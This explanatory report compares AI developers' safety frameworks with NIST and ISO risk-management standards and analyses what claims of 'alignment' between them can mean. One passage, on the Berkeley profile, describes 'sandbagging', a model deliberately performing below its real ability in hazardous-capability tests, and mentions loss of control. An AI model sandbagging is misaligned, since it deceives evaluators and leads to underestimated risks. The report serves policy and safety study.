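# Aligning corporate AI safety frameworks with recognised risk-management standards

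## Safety frameworks and risk-management standards: the background

A safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will find, assess and reduce the catastrophic risks those models may pose, such as help with making biological weapons or with large cyberattacks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Risk-management standards are older and more general. Recognised bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), publish them to guide organisations in identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating many sorts of risk.

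AI safety frameworks and risk-management standards developed separately. AI developers began writing frameworks in 2023, largely in their own terms, while the standards draw on decades of practice in fields such as medical devices and aviation. Lawmakers and regulators increasingly expect safety frameworks to draw on recognised standards, and some developers state that theirs do. It is not obvious what a company is claiming when it says that its framework follows a standard, or how outsiders could check the claim. People often call this agreement between documents "alignment", which is unrelated to the word's more usual meaning in AI, whether a system behaves as humans intend.

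### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger set safeguards or decisions when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI aims to prevent "severe harm", by which it means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

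OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then protect the model with security controls and have safeguards against misuse ready before outsiders get access. It must also have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it on a large scale inside the company. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction. At that level, safeguards also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model. The company commits to halt development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

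That commitment became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level. It tightened isolation and monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and judged the strengthened safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, as described in its *Safety overview* (2026).

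So the threshold did real work: it delayed a product. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided when the model had crossed it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Under the framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result. An outsider who wanted to check the promise to halt would soon run into trouble. OpenAI paused some activities and continued others under stricter controls, and whether that kept the promise depends on when the company had specified its Critical safeguards, a date it gave in neither announcement. (OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the wording may change.)

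### How the frameworks came about

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on 19 September of that year. It defined levels of capability and the mitigations each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies in the same year. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended much the same design, with thresholds fixed in advance, mitigations tied to each, and readiness to pause. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) records that OpenAI published its first version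 in December 2023, and that Google DeepMind published its own before a summit at which more companies promised to adopt such policies.

At that summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and elsewhere agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The commitments, preserved in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but fairly specific. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to explain how it had chosen them. It would develop and deploy models further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and in the extreme case it would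 not develop or deploy a model at all.

The Seoul text also mentions standards. The companies promised to "contribute to and take into account" emerging best practice, international standards and science. They named no standard, and a company can take one into account without following it. The text is similarly loose about checking compliance. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but each company need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging whether it keeps to its framework.

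Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). The number of companies with frameworks more than doubled that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Of the other eight signatories, six had published nothing similar when METR compiled its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

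METR found that all twelve documents describe deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine contain capability thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development. Cohere and Nvidia focus more on risks in particular domains, such as unlawful discrimination, than on catastrophic risks alone.

Legislators have since built on these voluntary documents, including in California and the European Union, and developers have responded by publishing more documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still calls "the voluntary framework". Anyone testing a company's claim about a standard therefore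 first has to establish which document the claim refers to.

### What a standard is and who writes one

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compare the two kinds of document in detail in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*. They describe international standards as documents developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body, and reviewed every few years. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister organisation for electrical and electronic technology, publish most of the relevant standards, often jointly.

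ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country. Its standards are developed by more than 250 technical committees. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which can vote, or as an observing member, which may comment but not vote. The committees' experts come from the relevant industry, consumer associations, universities, non-governmental organisations and governments, according to *Developing Standards within ISO*, a guide from ANSI, the American national body.

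A new standard starts as a proposal, which a simple majority of the committee's participating members must approve. ISO also requires at least five of them to support it actively and nominate experts. A working group of experts, who sit as individuals rather than representing their countries, then writes successive drafts until they agree that they have the best technical solution. National bodies comment and vote on later drafts. If there is a final ballot, the draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, according to Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle*.

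This procedure prevents any single company from writing a standard to suit itself, as it can with its own safety framework. But industry experts help to draft the rules that their employers will later cite, and the process is slow. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years and that IEC review periods run from three to twelve years. By contrast, Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A company that compares its framework with a standard might find the comparison out of date a few months later because the framework has been replaced.

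Some influential documents come from outside the ISO system. The best known is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It is voluntary guidance, and developers and lawmakers commonly cite it alongside the ISO standards.

### Four kinds of standard

"Standard" covers documents that do quite different jobs.

| Kind | What it covers | Examples |
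|---|---|---|
| Risk-management guidance | How an organisation should go about handling risk in general | ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894, its application to AI |
| Management-system standard | Requirements for how an organisation runs its processes | ISO/IEC 42001, for AI |
| Product-safety standard | How to judge and reduce the harm that a product may do | ISO 14971, for medical devices; ISO/IEC Guide 51, for people who write safety standards |
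| Technical method | How to choose or carry out a particular technique of analysis or testing | ISO 31010, on risk-assessment techniques; IEC 61025, on fault tree analysis |

A company can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements, but not against ISO 31000, which only makes recommendations. A certificate covers how an organisation works. A factory with an excellent management system can still make a dangerous product, which is why industries such as medical devices also have product-safety standards. Engineers have long used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Ziosi and colleagues found little research on how well such techniques apply to the most advanced AI.

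A safety framework overlaps with every row of the table because it has rules about who decides, a process for assessing risk, conditions for releasing a product, and tests. A company that says "We follow international standards" could mean standards for any of these.

### The vocabulary of risk

The standards share a set of terms, most of which ISO defines in a vocabulary of its own, ISO 31073. A public swimming pool is enough to show how they fit together. (The numbers are invented.)

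The standards define *risk* differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while ISO 14971 defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. For a town council that owns an outdoor pool, a rainy summer is a risk under ISO 31000 because it threatens ticket sales, but not under ISO 14971, because nobody gets hurt. This difference matters for an AI company, whose objectives include revenue and beating competitors to market. It could manage risks to those objectives very competently and still leave the public exposed to harm.

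Before anyone inspects the pool, the council sets its *risk criteria*, which it will use to judge whether a risk is significant or acceptable. Suppose it decides that no single hazard may cause more than one death per million visits. That limit is its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it will accept. It includes both a probability and a severity, as a useful tolerance must.

*Risk identification* means finding, recognising and describing risks. The pool's staff walk round and list what could go wrong: a toddler could wander in through the gate, chlorine could leak, or someone could dive into the shallow end. A list copied from another pool would miss any risks specific to this one.

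In *risk analysis*, the staff work out how each of these could happen, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and how well existing precautions work. For the shallow end, they measure the depth, count how many people dive there despite the signs, and look up injury records. They estimate one death per 200,000 visits.

*Risk evaluation* means comparing that estimate with the criteria. One in 200,000 is five times the council's limit, so the council has to act on the risk, close the pool, or look for better evidence.

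*Risk treatment* is whatever the council does to change the risk. It could remove the source by deepening the water, make an accident less likely by posting a lifeguard, or limit the damage by training staff to handle spinal injuries. The risk that remains afterwards is the *residual risk*. If the lifeguard brings the estimate down to one death per two million visits, the council can accept the risk. It has to repeat the comparison to know that, so ISO/IEC Guide 51 puts evaluation both before and after treatment.

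In AI, a *model evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working code to exploit a software flaw. In the standards' terms it belongs to risk analysis, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that people easily confuse it with risk evaluation. In the pool example, it corresponds to measuring the depth of the water, which is useful but not enough to tell how many swimmers will die or whether the council should accept that number. A developer could run hundreds of model evaluations without carrying out a risk evaluation in the standards' sense. If its staff relied on the word "evaluation" when drawing up a crosswalk (a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another), they would record a match where there was none.

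## The standards that developers and laws refer to

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on 26 January 2023, nearly eight months before Anthropic published the first corporate AI safety framework. Congress had called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST held three large workshops and took public comments on two drafts. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size, in any sector, with any use for AI, so it applies to a hospital that buys software to read X-rays as well as to a developer like OpenAI.

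Because the NIST framework is so broad, little of it is specific to the most capable models. Safety is one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside reliability, security, accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. NIST does give safety some priority, and says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough risk-management process.

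NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. Like ISO 31000, it counts good consequences as well as bad ones. But it also lists who can suffer harm, from individuals to society and the planet. A developer that looked only at threats to its own revenue would not be managing risk in NIST's sense, though it might be in ISO 31000's.

### The four functions

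The main part of the framework is the Core, a list of outcomes for an organisation to achieve. NIST sorts them into four functions, which it divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains staff and builds a culture that takes risk seriously | 6 | 19 |
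| Map | Works out what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks over time | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, then treats, monitors and reports the risks | 4 | 13 |

Govern applies across the whole organisation, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to a single AI system. Most users would start with Govern, go on to Map, and then move back and forth between Measure and Manage.

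Map, Measure and Manage correspond only loosely to risk identification, analysis and treatment. Map includes estimating the likelihood and size of each impact, which ISO would call analysis. Measure includes comparing the remaining risk with the organisation's tolerance, which ISO would call evaluation. A crosswalk that matched the functions to ISO's steps by name would misplace both tasks.

NIST words each subcategory as a state of affairs. Under Govern 2.3, for example, executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions" about the risks of developing and deploying AI. The Core contains no test of whether, or how well, an organisation has achieved this. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests practical steps, which are also voluntary. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the actions are not a checklist and organisations may choose which categories and subcategories to apply,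 so a company that adopts only ten of the 72 subcategories is still using the framework as NIST expressly permits.

### What the framework contains on catastrophic risk

A few subcategories matter most for a developer whose product might help to kill thousands of people. Map 1.5 reads "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under Measure 2.6, the organisation demonstrates before deployment that the system is safe, that it can fail safely, and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Under Manage 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

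Together these come close to the process in the swimming-pool example: set a limit, estimate the risk, compare the two, and decide. But NIST leaves the limit to the organisation, stating that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which it defines as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST says that an organisation should follow any limit already set by law or its industry, and define a "reasonable" one if there is none. A developer that wrote down a very high tolerance and stayed below it would satisfy Map 1.5 and that part of Measure 2.6.

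Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve outside assessors, in-house specialists who were not the system's main builders, or both. A company can therefore meet it with its own employees, provided they come from a different team. The organisation should also consult outside experts and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", which it sets itself.

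NIST's strongest statement on catastrophic risk is in the introductory part of its framework, outside the Core. It says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, including where "catastrophic risks are present", "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. No subcategory repeats this, so a company could record a match for all 72 without considering the only passage on when to stop.

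The sentence is also hard to apply because NIST does not define "present" or "sufficiently managed", or say who should judge. Readers could disagree about whether OpenAI's partial pause on Astra counts as ceasing development until the risks were manageable, since some development continued.

NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk, that laboratory results may differ from what happens in the real world, and that some risks may be latent when a developer first looks for them. An inability to measure a risk does not imply that it is low. The Core therefore has organisations document the risks they cannot measure (Measure 1.1) and consider other ways to track them (Measure 3.2). NIST also concedes that, while risk tolerances remain difficult to specify, there may be contexts in which a risk-management framework "is not yet readily applicable". It gives no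 examples, but rare catastrophes from a new kind of model with no accident records seem to fit.

A smaller flaw is that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework defines residual risk in two ways, which could confuse anyone drawing up a crosswalk. The introductory part follows an ISO vocabulary and defines it as the risk remaining after treatment, but Manage 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". If a council puts a lifeguard on duty at the swimming pool, the first definition includes whatever danger of diving is left. Under the second, the council might leave that danger out because it has mitigated it.

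### The Generative AI Profile

NIST adapts the framework to particular settings through profiles, which select and expand parts of the Core. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024, helps organisations identify risks particular to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them, according to NIST's overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*.

An online summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists the profile's twelve risks. They include information security, data privacy, intellectual property, harmful bias, "confabulation" (NIST's word for a model's confident falsehoods) and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The profile therefore covers two of the three areas in OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. It does not list the third, AI self-improvement,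 or loss of control over an AI system.

Some of the suggested actions resemble those in developers' safety frameworks. Before developing a highly capable model, an organisation should plan to test periodically whether it could help with such weapons or with offensive hacking. It should set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them when deciding whether to deploy. It should also plan how to halt development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable negative risk, which makes the stopping rule from the framework's introduction one of the suggested actions. These actions are all voluntary, and the organisation decides what is unacceptable.

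### What NIST has changed since

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current but will probably be replaced soon. NIST originally planned a formal review by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST says a revision is in progress.

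The instruction applies most directly to Govern 3, which covers workforce diversity, and to Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. The subcategories quoted above on tolerance, assessment and the decision to proceed do not deal with the listed subjects, so NIST does not need to change them to follow the instruction. NIST could still renumber the subcategories or rewrite more than it has to, so a company that cites the framework should give the version number.

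A profile for critical infrastructure is at an earlier stage. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note that NIST released on 7 April, Sheh and Stanley (2026) explain that the profile will guide infrastructure operators who want to use AI. Their examples include software agents that respond to cyberattacks, systems that monitor industrial plants, and autonomous robots with backup safety systems. Sheh and Stanley stress deterministic behaviour, explainability and the ability to fail safely, which are hard for a large language model to achieve.

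The profile's main readers will be operators, who are further down the supply chain than AI developers. But NIST wants operators to use it to tell developers and vendors what they need, so it could reach an AI company as a customer's demands. NIST was still gathering a "community of interest" in April, according to its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the profile as a concept note.

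That page's name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, under which federal agencies use "super intelligence", or SI, as their term for AI. NIST is changing its publications to match. A document about "SI" from late 2026 may therefore be about AI in general rather than machines cleverer than people.

NIST has also published AI guidance outside the AI RMF. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes a draft of 16 December 2025 on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST organised the draft around the outcomes in its separate Cybersecurity Framework, so a developer that followed it would be following a different standard from the AI RMF.

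The publications of autumn 2026 are closer to the work of frontier developers:

- In October, NIST and two other federal agencies released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable agents. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, reports that they are aimed especially at models that a developer has not yet released and models with reduced safeguards.
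- On 2 November, NIST published a report on a workshop in May about managing AI incidents, which more than 400 people attended. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists possible next steps, among them an update to its general guidelines on cybersecurity incidents and new resources to help model developers prepare.
- On 24 November came a first public draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using AI. Comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) are open until 22 February 2027.

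The draft on uplift may matter more to safety frameworks than the revision of the AI RMF. Whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons depends largely on how much it helps a person who could not otherwise make such a weapon, and each company has so far chosen its own way of measuring that.

### The ISO documents

ISO and IEC documents use "shall" for requirements, which an organisation must meet before it can claim conformity, and "should" for recommendations. Of the four documents that matter most here, only ISO/IEC 42001 places requirements on a company that develops AI.

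ISO 31000, now in its 2018 edition, is the most general of these standards. Its three parts are principles, advice on building risk management into the way an organisation runs, and a process. In addition to the steps in the swimming-pool example, the process requires the organisation to consult the people concerned, define the scope of the exercise, keep records, and check later whether anything has changed.

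ISO 31000 recommends that an organisation specify how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take relative to its objectives. The options for treating risk then include avoiding it by dropping the activity, sharing it through contracts or insurance, keeping it by an informed decision, and taking on more of it to pursue an opportunity. These options suit a firm managing its finances, but they fit less well when the people who would bear the harm are outside the firm. Insurance against a pandemic, for example, would protect an AI developer's finances but not people's health.

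ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023 within weeks of the NIST framework, applies ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the structure of ISO 31000 and adds remarks where AI makes a difference. Its annexes are the most useful part for a developer. One lists possible objectives for an organisation's AI, such as safety, security, fairness and robustness. Another lists sources of risk, including a complex environment, a high level of automation and problems with training data. A third relates risk management to the stages of a system's life. It too is guidance, with no certification and no threshold for catastrophic harm. A team could use the annexes as prompts when looking for risks, but would have to add scenarios such as engineered pathogens itself.

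ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) provides guidance on safety for committees that write product standards, so a company cannot be certified to it and would not normally claim to follow it. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 42001 ties the limit of tolerable risk to society in this way. Under Guide 51, a developer could not settle what is tolerable by consulting its own objectives.

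The guide also ranks ways to reduce risk. Designers should first make the product inherently safer, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. For an AI model, the first step might mean leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. The second might be a filter that blocks harmful answers, and the third a usage policy. The order reflects long experience of people ignoring warnings and guards failing. It is less certain that the order suits AI, since removing knowledge from a model may also remove legitimate uses, and a capable model might work out what its developer left out.

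The one most likely to appear on a company's website is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, because a company can obtain a certificate for it. It contains requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and routines through which an organisation controls its work on AI. Top management has to adopt a policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation then has to:

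- set criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable AI risks;
- assess risks against those criteria and choose treatments;
- assess the possible consequences of its AI systems for individuals, groups and societies;
- audit itself, have management review the results, and correct what is wrong.

An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality, documentation and incident reporting. The organisation compares its chosen risk treatments with the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it has adopted and why it left any out. It also decides which parts of its business the management system covers, so two certified companies can have different controls for different activities.

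The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk. If the town council set its limit at one death per thousand visits, wrote the limit down, assessed every hazard against it and held regular audits, it could have an exemplary management system even though its pool was lethal. The standard does make it harder for a developer to have no criteria or to leave them unwritten, which helps when decisions would otherwise depend on who happens to be making them.

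### Adapting the standards to general-purpose models

The NIST and ISO documents apply to AI of every kind. The most detailed attempt to adapt them to the largest models is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. The profile builds on the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894, which it describes as "generic voluntary guidance", and is written mainly for developers of large, state-of-the-art models. Version 1.1, from January 2025, incorporates actions from NIST's Generative AI Profile.

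The profile keeps NIST's functions and subcategories and adds guidance under them. Its main change is to set a minimum. NIST lets users choose among the subcategories, but Barrett and colleagues name nine high-priority steps, tied to eleven of the 72 subcategories, as the baseline for anyone who uses their profile.

Several of the nine steps make NIST's wording considerably more specific. Manage 1.1, the decision to proceed, becomes a check before every major stage of development or investment, so a company would face it before a large training run as well as before release. Under Map 1.5, developers should "set risk-tolerance thresholds to prevent unacceptable risks", whereas NIST only told them to determine and document their tolerances. The example quoted is NIST's sentence about ceasing development when catastrophic risks are present. This puts NIST's stopping rule in the step where a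 company sets its limits, which makes the rule much harder to overlook.

Other steps deal with finding risks. Developers should identify foreseeable misuse, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and ask whether the model could have catastrophic effects. They should have testers attack the model to expose dangerous abilities, and keep track of important risks that nobody can yet measure. The guidance also covers loss of control and "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability when tested for hazardous capabilities. A developer that ignored sandbagging could follow its testing procedure correctly and still underestimate what the model can do.

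A developer should also take on any risk-management task for which it has substantially better information or ability than others in the supply chain. A model's developer usually knows more about its dangerous capabilities than a company that builds an app on it, so under this rule the developer cannot leave that company to look for them.

The baseline's eleven subcategories omit Measure 1.3, on independent assessors, and Measure 2.6, which compares residual risk with tolerance. The baseline does mention independent auditing, as one example of a control to use "as appropriate". The profile covers the other subcategories elsewhere, but a company that met only the baseline could set a threshold without committing to show that its model stays below it.

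Barrett and colleagues also applied the guidance to existing models on a trial basis and mapped it to regulations and to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They intend regulators and evaluators to use the profile when judging how far a developer has followed good practice, and it is specific enough to be somewhat useful for that. But researchers wrote it, no standards body has approved it, and nobody can be certified to it.

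The European effort has more official weight and a different target. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to write standards in support of the EU's AI Act. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. A joint committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards.

The committee could not simply adopt the ISO documents. The Commission wanted standards about the risks a particular AI product poses to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, while ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 42001 start from an organisation and its objectives. So JTC 21 has been drafting its own standards on risk management and quality management. The quality management standard overlaps in subject with ISO/IEC 42001.

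The work on the standards missed its original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed it up, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included small groups to finish the most delayed drafts and permission to skip the usual final vote. The quality-management draft, prEN 18286, was the first to go out for public enquiry, on 30 October 2025.

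Even when finished, these standards will provide little guidance for a frontier developer's safety framework. The Commission's request covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, but not the catastrophic risks of general-purpose models. For those risks, the EU has relied since 2025 on a code of practice that developers can use to show compliance until suitable standards exist.

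### The documents compared

None of the NIST or ISO documents sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must stop. They differ mainly in who should choose that limit.

| Document | Issuer | Kind | Date | Certification | Acceptable level of catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | Voluntary guidance | January 2023; under revision | No | The organisation sets its own tolerance; development should cease where catastrophic risks are present, until it can manage them |
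| Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | NIST | Voluntary guidance | July 2024 | No | No level; suggests thresholds and a plan to halt if risk is unacceptable |
| Critical-infrastructure profile | NIST | Planned voluntary guidance | Concept note, April 2026 | No | No level in the concept note |
| ISO 31000 | ISO | Guidance | 2018 | No | The organisation decides, relative to its objectives |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | February 2023 | No | As ISO 31000 |
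| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | ISO and IEC | Guidance for writers of standards | 2014 | No | No level; what is tolerable depends on the current values of society |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Requirements for a management system | December 2023 | Yes | The organisation must set criteria, but chooses them itself |
| Berkeley profile, version 1.1 | Researchers based mainly at UC Berkeley | Voluntary guidance | January 2025 | No | The developer should set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks |
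| Standards for the AI Act | CEN and CENELEC | Standards for high-risk AI systems | Requested May 2023; first draft for public enquiry October 2025 | Intended for checks under the AI Act | Outside the request, which does not cover catastrophic risks from general-purpose models |

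## What it can mean to say that a framework is aligned with a standard

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that developers' safety frameworks "do not fully align with international risk management standards". A developer could say that its own framework does align, and both statements could be true, because people use "align" for anything from briefly mentioning a standard to passing an audit against it.

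Saying that a framework is aligned with a standard can mean at least six things. The table applies each meaning to Map 1.5, the NIST subcategory under which an organisation determines and documents its risk tolerances.

| Claim | What the developer is stating | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | Our framework refers to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework | The framework contains no such reference, or nobody used the document it names |
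| Crosswalk | This section of our framework relates to Map 1.5 | The section has nothing to do with risk tolerance |
| Incorporation | Our framework commits us to do what Map 1.5 describes | The framework contains no such commitment, or a weaker one |
| Conformity | We have determined and documented our tolerances, and we meet every other requirement that applies | The company fails to meet one applicable requirement |
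| Certification | An outside body has confirmed our conformity, within a stated scope | The certificate has lapsed, its issuer is not independent, or the activity is outside its scope |
| Result | We keep risk within a reasonable limit, which is the point of having a tolerance | The limit is unreasonable, or the company went over it |

The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a developer can make good on a later one without the earlier ones. Four invented developers, with invented figures, show how:

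- Ashdown's framework contains the sentence "Our approach is informed by the NIST AI Risk Management Framework." It sets no risk tolerance.
- Burwell has published a table that matches all 72 NIST subcategories to sections of its framework. The section listed for Map 1.5 commits Burwell to set and record a risk tolerance, and then sets one: Burwell will not release a model that has more than an even chance of causing a million deaths within a year. No model has come anywhere near that.
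- Carrick has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It covers the products that Carrick sells to businesses, but not the training of new models.
- Denholm mentions no standard. Its framework forbids the release of any model with more than a one in 100,000 chance of causing a thousand deaths within a year. Last spring its staff put a new model's risk at one in 20,000, and Denholm held the model back for four months until better safeguards had brought the estimate below the limit.

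### Citing a standard

Ashdown's sentence is true if somebody at the company read the NIST document and used something from it. An outsider could prove it false only by showing that nobody did, which would require access to the company's files and staff. It would be about as hard to show that a company had broken the promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to "take into account" international standards.

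Readers can at least use a citation to identify what to compare the framework with, especially if the citation gives a version and a provision. Anyone who looks up Map 1.5 can see that Ashdown's framework has nothing to match it. But Ashdown never stated that its framework matched Map 1.5, so the gap does not make its sentence false.

### What a crosswalk can show

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for comparing documents on cybersecurity and privacy. It defines a crosswalk as a mapping that records only that two items are related. Burwell's 72 rows are a crosswalk in this sense, so they are weaker evidence of alignment than they look. A row doesn't show whether the two items are equivalent, whether one is a step towards the other, or whether they merely overlap. It is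 false only if the items are unrelated.

A row in a crosswalk can contain very little. In Microsoft's crosswalk between the NIST framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST hosts on its website, the whole entry for Map 1.5 is "6.1.1 Objective", although other rows call the same clause "6.1.1 General". The match is sensible, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria. But a company could have criteria for sorting individual risks without having decided how much risk it will accept in total, and the entry doesn't show whether Microsoft thought the two were the same.

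Measure 2.6 requires that residual risk not exceed the tolerance. Microsoft lists four items for it: event logs, monitoring, verification and validation, and risk assessment. All four would help a company find out whether its system met this requirement, but a company could do them all and still release a system it had found to exceed the tolerance.

Experts can also disagree about which rows to leave empty. The *ISO/IEC 23894 Crosswalk to the NIST AI RMF* (2025), from INCITS, an American committee on information technology standards, is more careful than most and marks whether each match covers all or only part of a clause. It lists one ISO clause, on communication and consultation, as having no counterpart in the NIST framework. Someone else could reasonably have matched that clause to NIST's subcategory on collecting feedback from people outside the development team (Govern 5.1) or to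 the one on regular engagement with "relevant AI actors" (Map 5.2).

The level of detail in a mapping matters too. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's AI Verify and several other documents under NIST's four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). This helps introduce unfamiliar documents, but it would be a poor test of alignment, because almost any safety framework has something on each function. Scarfone and colleagues note that mapping broad headings is quicker but generally less valuable, but warn that mapping every detail may take more time than is practical.

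Two stricter methods are supportive mapping and set-theory mapping. In a supportive mapping, the expert records whether an item that helps achieve another is one possible way of doing it, a necessary part of it or a prerequisite for it. In a set-theory mapping, the expert records whether one item contains the other, equals it, overlaps with it or is unrelated, and whether the comparison is of wording, meaning or results. The basis of comparison can change the answer. For example, two NIST documents contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities and credentials, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The sentences only overlap in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

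Burwell's table would look worse under this method. Burwell's commitment to set and record a tolerance means the same as Map 1.5 and uses nearly the same words. Comparing results means looking at what happens when a company follows each text. A company with a reasonable tolerance would sometimes have to hold a model back, but Burwell would never have to. Denholm's rule shares little wording with Map 1.5 and covers only part of its meaning, because Denholm has a tolerance for mass deaths but none for, say, breaches of privacy.

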